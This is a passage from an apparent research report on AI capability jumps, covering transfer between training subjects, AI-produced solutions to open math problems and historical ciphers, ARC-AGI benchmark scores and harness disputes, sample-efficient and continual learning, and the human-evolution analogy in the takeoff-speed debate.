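Training on puzzles can improve a model's math even when training on math doesn't help it with puzzles. This is probably because the model already learned a lot of math from text, and any practice in careful reasoning helps it use that knowledge. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, gives this explanation. It reports strong transfer among math, code and science, which are common in training text, and very little benefit for abstract logic, which is rarer. If this is right, much of what looks like transfer is a model getting better at using what it already learned from text.

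Some apparent transfer is even more superficial. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to construct mathematical counterexamples and tested it on a standard set of 500 math problems. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked solutions, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The starting score was low largely because the model did not present its answers in the required format, which it learned to do in the imitation stage. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence that a skill carried over.

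Outside the reasoning subjects, the gains are small. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared two ways of training models on math alone. Models trained to imitate solutions lost some unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning preserved those skills better but didn't improve them much. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that two small models kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and coding after training on math, and concluded that reasoning patterns transfer effectively. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model that only keeps its old score hasn't transferred anything.

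Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on math made them better at picking good code, but practice on code helped little with math. One suggested reason is that tests for code miss some errors, so training sometimes rewards a bad choice. Epoch AI's early comparison of Claude models in coding and math suggests a similar asymmetry.

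Rewards in different subjects are not on the same scale, so a fair comparison of training subjects needs a shared test outside all of them. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses such a test to compare training on games, math and code. Several of these studies used models with four billion parameters or fewer, and the largest models may transfer more of what they learn.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model that solves an open problem can't have memorized the answer, because nobody had it. In fall 2026, AI solved hundreds of open problems.

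Matrix multiplication is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and that decades of further work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and in November it released another that nothing lower is, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4.

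Both proofs do more than extend earlier work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the October method takes "a completely different approach" from its predecessors. The November proof links matrix multiplication to a task that seems to have little to do with it, checking whether a list contains duplicates. If a faster way to multiply matrices existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink the networks that perform this check until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

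Also in November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem about connecting all the points in a network using links of the least total length. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Earlier algorithms came extremely close to that speed, but only those that made random choices reached it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified and simplified the result.

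These results are new, but the field was not new to the models, because developers train them heavily on math and computer science, including the research literature. OpenAI says that a general-purpose model, not a system built for math, produced an earlier result that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points one unit apart. That shows breadth, but a general-purpose model can still have had a great deal of practice in math.

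Math is also a collection of specialties, and there is good evidence of transfer between them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists six areas in which GPT-6 Astra produced new results, from group theory to lattice cryptography. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a proof that begins where his own paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably know. Few people know both literatures well, so a model that has read both may make the connection more easily than a person would.

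Some proofs contain constructions that specialists don't recognize. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture (a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems), wrote after a first look at OpenAI's proof that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A model that could only rearrange familiar arguments would be unlikely to produce this. But this is evidence of invention, which differs from transfer because a very inventive mathematician may be no better than average at unrelated work, such as running a restaurant.

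The successes also come from a much larger set of attempts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of related results. That is about one family for every 11 problems, a remarkable rate for open questions, but the model left most of them unsolved.

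### Ciphers from the archives

Historical ciphers are further from the usual training subjects. AFP reported in The Straits Times (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026) that AI engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September.

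Researchers had already been developing AI specifically for ciphers, but the surge in solutions came after the release of general-purpose models. So an advance made for other reasons changed a small field within weeks.

This is less impressive as evidence of far transfer. Church said that AI mostly brings persistence, and that many ciphers were unsolved because historians had more important things to do. The methods for breaking them were known and appear in models' training data. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because less relevant data exists, which fits the finding that gains from training follow what models had already been trained on. Projects with very unusual material still build their own systems. Historians at Notre Dame in Paris are using a specially trained one to transcribe 14,600 pages of heavily abbreviated medieval Latin.

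### What strong transfer would do to the base rate

When every field needs its own inventions, a breakthrough in one does nothing for the others. With strong transfer, a single advance could reach many fields at once, with no separate development in each. Suppose there are $m$ fields, each of which produces large jumps at AI Impacts' average rate of 0.001 a year, and that a jump in one field carries over to any other with probability $p$. The yearly rate in each field is then

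$$0.001 \times \left[1 + (m-1)\,p\right]$$

With 100 fields and no transfer, the rate stays at 0.001. If one jump in ten carries over, the rate is about 11 times as high. If seven in ten do, it is about 70 times as high, which is what an even chance of a jump within ten years requires. The jumps would also tend to happen at the same time, so averaging over all the fields would do little to smooth them out.

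This calculation assumes that the 100 fields keep making their own discoveries and passing them on. But if they all come to depend on the same few models, the number of separate lines of research will be closer to one than to 100. Each field then jumps about as often as the models do, and the broad index of AI capabilities has shown no jump of more than about two years. Strong transfer would then make fields move together without making jumps more frequent.

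Even if a model's general ability has grown smoothly for years, its entry into a field can cause a sudden jump there, because the field has its own, often much slower, record of progress. The matrix multiplication exponent, for example, fell by about 0.008 a year on average between 1969 and 2024. At that rate the drop from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken 15 years, so it came about 13 years early, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But most of the earlier progress was before 1990. From then until 2024 the exponent fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371, and at that pace the drop to 2.25 would have taken around 800 years.

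So a model that improves steadily can cause a very large jump in a narrow trend. OpenAI's October release reached hundreds of narrow topics on the same day. Many of these jumps may matter little outside their fields. Maier notes, for example, that the new exponent will not change practical computing.

The number of fields AI can enter this way depends on how far its skills transfer. The clearest successes so far are in math, programming and code-breaking, where there is plenty of relevant text and someone can check whether an answer is right. In fields that lack either, developers may still have to collect data and train specifically for the field, and how quickly they can do that would limit progress.

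## Sample-efficient learning: new skills from little experience

A system that could learn from little experience would spare developers most of the work of collecting data for each new field. It might learn a hospital's billing rules from a manual and a week of practice, as a new employee does, even if its training data contained no billing records.

### Buying skill with data

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience. Chollet objected to measuring skill at particular tasks, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or enough knowledge built in by hand. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played about 45,000 years' worth of games against itself. Someone who plays eight hours a day for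 ten years gets a little over three years' worth, so the program had used more than 13,000 times as much experience.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. In simplified form, a system earns this much on one task:

$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Its intelligence is an average over many tasks. *Generalization difficulty* is how much the situations in the test differ from those encountered during practice. Suppose two people have the same skill in Portuguese, one after 300 hours of study and the other after 3,000. The first learned ten times as efficiently, unless that person had a head start from already speaking Spanish. The full formula relies on the lengths of computer programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it is no use as a practical test.

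### The grid puzzles

Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside, a restriction meant to give people and machines roughly the same prior knowledge.

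Language models scored poorly on the puzzles for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

The size of this step depends on the comparison. Language models had gained 1.25 points a year, and at that rate the next 70.7 points would have taken about 57 years, which would make o3 a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But programs built specially for the puzzles had done much better. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that the winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. These programs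 had gained around 8 points a year, so o3 was less than three years ahead of them. (The contests and the o3 test used slightly different sets of puzzles.)

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of only 24% in that year's competition, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

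By then, the foundation had begun to doubt that the puzzles still measured learning. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model will have seen something close to almost any puzzle in the test, and its skill will again come from extensive training rather than efficient learning. The foundation believes this happened with leading models, intentionally or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. That is the puzzles' usual color code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

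### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and make a plan. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They kept most of the games private and made these harder than the public games and different in kind.

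The score depends on how much experience the player needs. If people typically complete a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Twice the human number of actions earns 25%, and ten times earns 1%. In practice, testers stop a model at five times the human number to save money, so a very slow model gets nothing. Later levels have more weight because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck.

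Squaring the ratio makes progress look more abrupt. If a model goes from using five times as many actions as a human to using the same number, it has become five times as efficient, but its score on that level rises from 4% to 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the top verified score to 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

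In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between steps. In the second harness, the model at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization's staff had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

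### Why a model that proved a conjecture scored 7.8%

Before it scored 7.8% on these games, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected after losing any one link has a collection of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. It seems odd that a model could prove this and then fail at a game that members of the public can finish in ten minutes.

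Much of the explanation was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that hurt the model's performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. The model could still see its recent moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

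A score of 38.3% is still well below Astra's score two months later, so memory can't be the whole explanation. A conjecture also has a precisely stated goal, a large literature and an exact way to check a proof, whereas a player of these games has to discover the goal.

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize used such a plain harness because a clever one can contain much of its designer's intelligence, and the test is supposed to measure the model's. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one in a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% in another.

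Others got much higher scores from the same models. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on those games in the official harness. But the public games are the easier ones, and anyone can study them. Schema also reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score.

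The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his answer to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings open to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now has two official setups. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing long sessions.

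The choice also makes a large difference to the latest models' scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4, also gives the standard scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
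| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Google models got their highest scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude presumably did too. Even the models' ranking depends on the harness.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a very large improvement in about two months. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made it too.

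The Provider Adapter seems the fairer setup for measuring how much experience a system needs. The people in the human study could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, and anyone who uses these models will choose the settings that make them work. The standard harness also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. Astra did this well, inventing a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which steps came next.

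In a third setup, where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. In July, Schema's designers had instructed earlier models to do something close to this. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models, and at least in this case a later model used a similar method without a harness built around it.

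### What counts as the human level

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The listed results add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%.

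The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect the baseline. To score 100%, a system has to match the typical successful player on every level of every game. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with its memory restored was only ten points behind the average tester in July, although its official score was so low that it seemed barely able to play.

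The selection of games also favored people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on them and dropped or revised those that too few could solve. This makes sense for a test meant to find things that people learn easily and machines don't, but it makes the gap on these games weak evidence of the gap on new tasks in general. On the other hand, staff asked players to wrap up after about 20 minutes per game, and some who failed might have succeeded with more time.

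These objections matter for the early 2026 scores, which made AI look further behind than it was, but they matter less for Astra, which beat even the baseline of successful players on nearly every level.

### What the action count leaves out

Only moves in the game count as experience. A model can think for any length of time between moves, or consider a thousand moves before making one, without lowering its score. Astra used little experience, but its thinking was expensive at September's prices. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its testers around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win.

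The score also doesn't account for a model's training. Chollet's formula divides by all relevant experience, so a model that had already practiced on thousands of similar games would get less credit for learning a new one quickly. ARC Prize tries to keep such practice from helping by making the private games unlike the public ones, but it can't inspect the data companies used to train the models it tests.

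Some smaller models score as one would expect if practice had helped on the older tests. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61% on ARC-AGI-2, but under 3% on the games. The gap could have other causes, since the games also require much longer attention. Still, a model that can learn a rule from three examples clearly won't always be able to learn a game.

Results from the competition for outside teams suggest that specialized systems can score well without a giant model. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, with a top score of 91.25%, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The winning programs can all run offline. But their designers knew what kind of task to expect, so the programs are weaker evidence of a general ability to learn than Astra's result is.

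ARC Prize itself does not call Astra AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. It plans to release a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

### Learning that lasts

Everything Astra learned about a game was in its input text. Playing did not change its *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so unless someone saved the notes, Astra would start the same game the next day as a beginner. Learning within a session can therefore be very efficient while learning that changes the model itself remains slow.

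The amount of text in training gives some idea of how slow. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion *tokens*, pieces of text that average around three quarters of an English word. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The ratio is at least

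$$\frac{36\ \text{trillion}\times 0.75}{100\ \text{million}} = 270{,}000$$

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Qwen3 learned 119 languages and dialects and a good deal of chemistry and law, while a 13-year-old usually knows one or two languages and little law. The child also sees and touches things, gets answers to questions, and has a brain that evolved to learn, which Chollet would count as a form of prior knowledge.

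Results from the BabyLM contest suggest that the basics of language don't require trillions of words. Entrants in the main track may use up to 100 million words, and the 2023 winner did better on the organizers' language tests than some models trained on trillions. However, those tests covered grammar and simple comprehension, and a model trained on so little text will lack specialist knowledge, such as how to treat pneumonia. Many entrants tried training their models on easy text before hard text, as one might teach a child, but this mostly failed. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computation tended to do better.

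So developers can partly make up for scarce data with computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this with only 200 million tokens. They trained several models on the same text, with much stronger safeguards than usual against memorizing it, and combined the models' predictions. They estimate that this approach, taken to its limit, needs about a fifth as much data as standard methods. That would help a developer who is running out of text, but it would close little of the 270,000-fold gap.

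Specialized models can learn from far less data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model was trained on only about a thousand puzzles and solved 44% of a public test set. GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet, had solved 5% of a different set. Vakde's model can only solve this kind of puzzle, and its training examples contained all the ideas it needed. The result shows that machines can sometimes learn from few examples without learning anything broad.

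*Continual learning* means repeatedly adding knowledge to a model's weights after its main training. The main obstacle is that new training tends to damage what the model already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, and its score on an older set of questions dropped by 89%. When they adjusted only a small set of memory entries closely tied to the new facts, the score dropped by 11%. This looks promising, but the model was learning facts, which are easier to teach than a trade.

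In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and then trained it on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without being able to look at it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it began to forget earlier ones.

Saved notes may be good enough for many purposes. A model that learned a company's software on Monday could read its own instructions on Tuesday, and so could every other copy of it, which would be an advantage over people, who have to learn one at a time. But notes only hold what a model can put into words, and a person's sense for when a customer is about to cancel may be too hard to write down. Whether AI can replace workers depends a great deal on whether notes can substitute for months of experience,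 and games that last a few minutes can't show that.

### What sample-efficient learning would do to the base rate

Much paid work leaves few records that a developer could train on. Suppose 200 occupations are like this, and developers can build datasets for ten of them a year. At that rate, AI would take 20 years to enter them all. A system that could learn any of these jobs in a few weeks could enter all 200 within months of its release. Measured by the number of occupations AI can do, that would be a jump of nearly 20 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

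Sample-efficient learning is a better reason than breadth to set the base rate aside, because it explains how change could be sudden. The past cases also lacked it, since nobody could put a steamship or telegraph cable to a new use by explaining the work to it.

The jump would be smaller if the amount of experience a system needs fell gradually. Suppose it halves every year, and the occupation with the most available experience has a thousand times as much as the one with the least. A thousandfold difference is about ten halvings, so AI would enter these occupations over about ten years, starting with those that have the most experience available. AI would enter them all at around the same time only if sample efficiency improved very suddenly or the occupations differed little in how much experience is available.

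The ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to the idea of a sudden improvement. In the standard harness, the top score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and the either-or pattern that ARC Prize saw in individual games looks like a threshold. But six months is too short to establish a trend that a model could break from, and the squared formula makes the rise look steeper than it was. The scores also passed through 8% and 30%, so the models did not master all the games at once.

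These games are also unusually well suited to learning. The rules stay the same, the game shows when a level is complete, and a player who makes a mistake can restart the level. Unfamiliar office software is fairly similar, so a system like Astra might learn to use it quickly without a large dataset. But a nurse can't start over with a patient after a mistake, and a negotiator may wait months to find out whether a deal was good. In work like that, even a very efficient learner would be limited by how quickly the work provides experience.

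## Human evolution as an earlier arrival of general ability

People who expect sudden progress in AI often point to human evolution, which produced the only species that can learn almost any job. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent in life's history of nearly four billion years. Human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. The argument is that if a modest change to an ape had such large effects, a modest improvement in AI might too.

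### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky thinks humans gained generality. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, he notes that building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never practiced, so natural selection can't have trained anyone for each subject separately. In his account, it favored brains that could chip hand axes and outwit other people, and the abilities of that kind of brain transferred to a much wider range of subjects.

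Selection adds genes, and not very many at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to make it work across a far wider range of subjects. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favor a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence could increase a great deal without exponentially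 more hardware.

He admits that we can infer little from this about the size of the gains. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and among living people the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3. The evidence supports even weaker conclusions about AI hardware. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would be using huge amounts of it long before AI reached human level. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly.

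### What evolution selected for

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contains the most influential reply. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution wasn't selecting for either. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends mostly on other things, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology but that selection didn't favor. Evolution also doesn't favor skills just because they will matter to distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a lot.

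On this account, evolution made steady progress on what it selected for, and technological ability rose sharply as a side effect. Because AI developers do select for useful ability, they should find the simple improvements as they go along, and usefulness should improve fairly smoothly.

Rohin Shah offered a comparison in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Someone who has studied physics for years may pick up abstract algebra quickly once they need it. A graph would show a sudden jump in their algebra ability but not in their physics ability. If they had set out to learn algebra from the start, the jump would have been much smaller.

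Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano gives a reason why AI might develop differently, then assumes that the difference will produce a smooth curve. Yudkowsky accepts that selecting for generality should change the curve somewhat. But he argues that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change that opened up many subjects at once, so such changes exist and AI developers could stumble on one too.

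He seems right that such changes exist, but this doesn't settle how developers will come across them. If half of the change is already useful, they will probably find and sell that half first. So far, AI has looked more like this than like the chimpanzee, whose partly general ability did not give it a partly human impact. Yudkowsky made this point in 2021 by asking where the chimpanzees were whose spaceships got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Partly general AI has already had a considerable impact. By late 2026, models that still couldn't do many ordinary jobs had proved famous conjectures and read centuries-old ciphers.

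One reason for the contrast is that people can cover for an AI's weaknesses. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, notes that an animal must be competent all round to survive, while a machine can be valuable despite large gaps in its abilities. Ngo still doubts that developers will reliably do better than evolution. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

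He also expects developers to have trouble selecting for exactly what they want. They may train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over. Important abilities could then appear as side effects again. Developers' heavy reliance on math and code today supports this objection. Shah replied that developers don't need to be especially clever as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. That works less well for abilities that are slow to test, such as long-term planning.

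### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The argument from evolution assumes that an individual human is far more capable than an individual ape in every area. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children that young because reading, arithmetic and school had not yet influenced them much.

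Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach food. The other six were social, such as copying a solution someone had shown them or using a person's pointing to find a reward. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
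|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees even beat the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. Yet a child of that age already has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's. Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire the other abilities that make adult humans so capable. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

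The tests have some weaknesses. A human ran all of them, which probably helped the children on the social tasks. They compared toddlers with half-grown or adult apes (the chimpanzees were ten years old on average), and some general abilities may develop later in people. The tests may also be poor at detecting differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of the tests, and the macaques did better on those of gaze and intentions. Either brain size matters less than people assume, or the tests don't measure the abilities that larger brains provide. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* raises the same problem with a bird whose brain weighs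 about 15 grams.

The results make it risky to treat the Moon landing as a measure of how much better one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain, though they don't rule out that humans have greater general intelligence.

### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people depend on tools, recipes and customs that no individual could invent in a lifetime. Each generation copies what the last one knew, adds a few improvements and passes on the result. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on a local fern called nardoo, which Aboriginal people ate safely because they knew how to prepare it. The explorers' large brains did not make up for their lack of this knowledge. They left out important steps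 and grew weaker although they were eating plenty of nardoo.

Henrich also describes a start-up problem. A large brain needs a lot of energy, and skill at copying others is of little use when they know little worth copying. Once a group has built up enough knowledge, better copiers leave more descendants, who preserve more knowledge and so make copying even more useful. Culture and brains can then drive each other's growth. If so, larger human brains were partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

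Ngo describes a way in which this could produce rapid change from steady improvement. Suppose each learner passes on a skill correctly with probability $p$, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of people in the chain who have the skill, counting its inventor, is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This gives 10 people when $p$ is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%, so small gains in accuracy make a large difference when accuracy is already high. But as one commenter on Ngo's essay objected, some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of skills a group can preserve could still grow gradually.

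Under Ngo's formula, chimpanzees may have little culture because a little of it is nearly useless to them, whereas Christiano's explanation is that evolution overlooked its value. Ngo put a 40% chance on near-uselessness being the main explanation and 45% on culture not being directly selected for. If a little of some ability is also useless for AI, developers who select for usefulness won't be able to build up to it in small, profitable steps.

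Culture also can't fully explain human ability. MacLean (2016) separates the question of how accumulated culture affects human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. The individual brain had to change, though it could have gained an ability to learn from others rather than a general improvement in reasoning.

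In this report's terms, humans seem mainly to have gained a kind of sample-efficient learning. Someone who can be told which mushrooms are poisonous doesn't need to find out by experience. The range of human skills then grew as there was more to learn, but most of that range is spread across the species, since no single person can smelt iron, remove an appendix and design a rocket.

Language models start with much of this inheritance because developers train them on a large part of what people have written down. A future AI can't be the first to gain access to human culture, so that part of the human leap seems unlikely to happen again.

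Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of objection, which he calls the argument from one-time gains. He replies that people may have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. They can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, and AI systems might do both. He also considers the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He doesn't think growth records can easily settle this, but he cites the printing press as a sign that better sharing kept bringing gains long after people had speech and writing.

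### Whether modern behavior appeared suddenly

Archaeologists also disagree about how abrupt the human leap was. Many once believed in a "human revolution" between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, when cave art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common in Europe. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago altered the brain and perhaps made fully modern language possible. Such an abrupt change would fit Yudkowsky's account well.

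Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), arguing that the supposed novelties had appeared in Africa much earlier, in different places and tens of thousands of years apart. The change looked sudden in Europe because modern humans arrived there with habits developed elsewhere. Later finds have mostly supported them. Researchers found engraved pieces of ochre more than 70,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa. In 2018, Brooks and others reported that people in Kenya used pigments and brought in volcanic glass from far away about 300,000 years ago.

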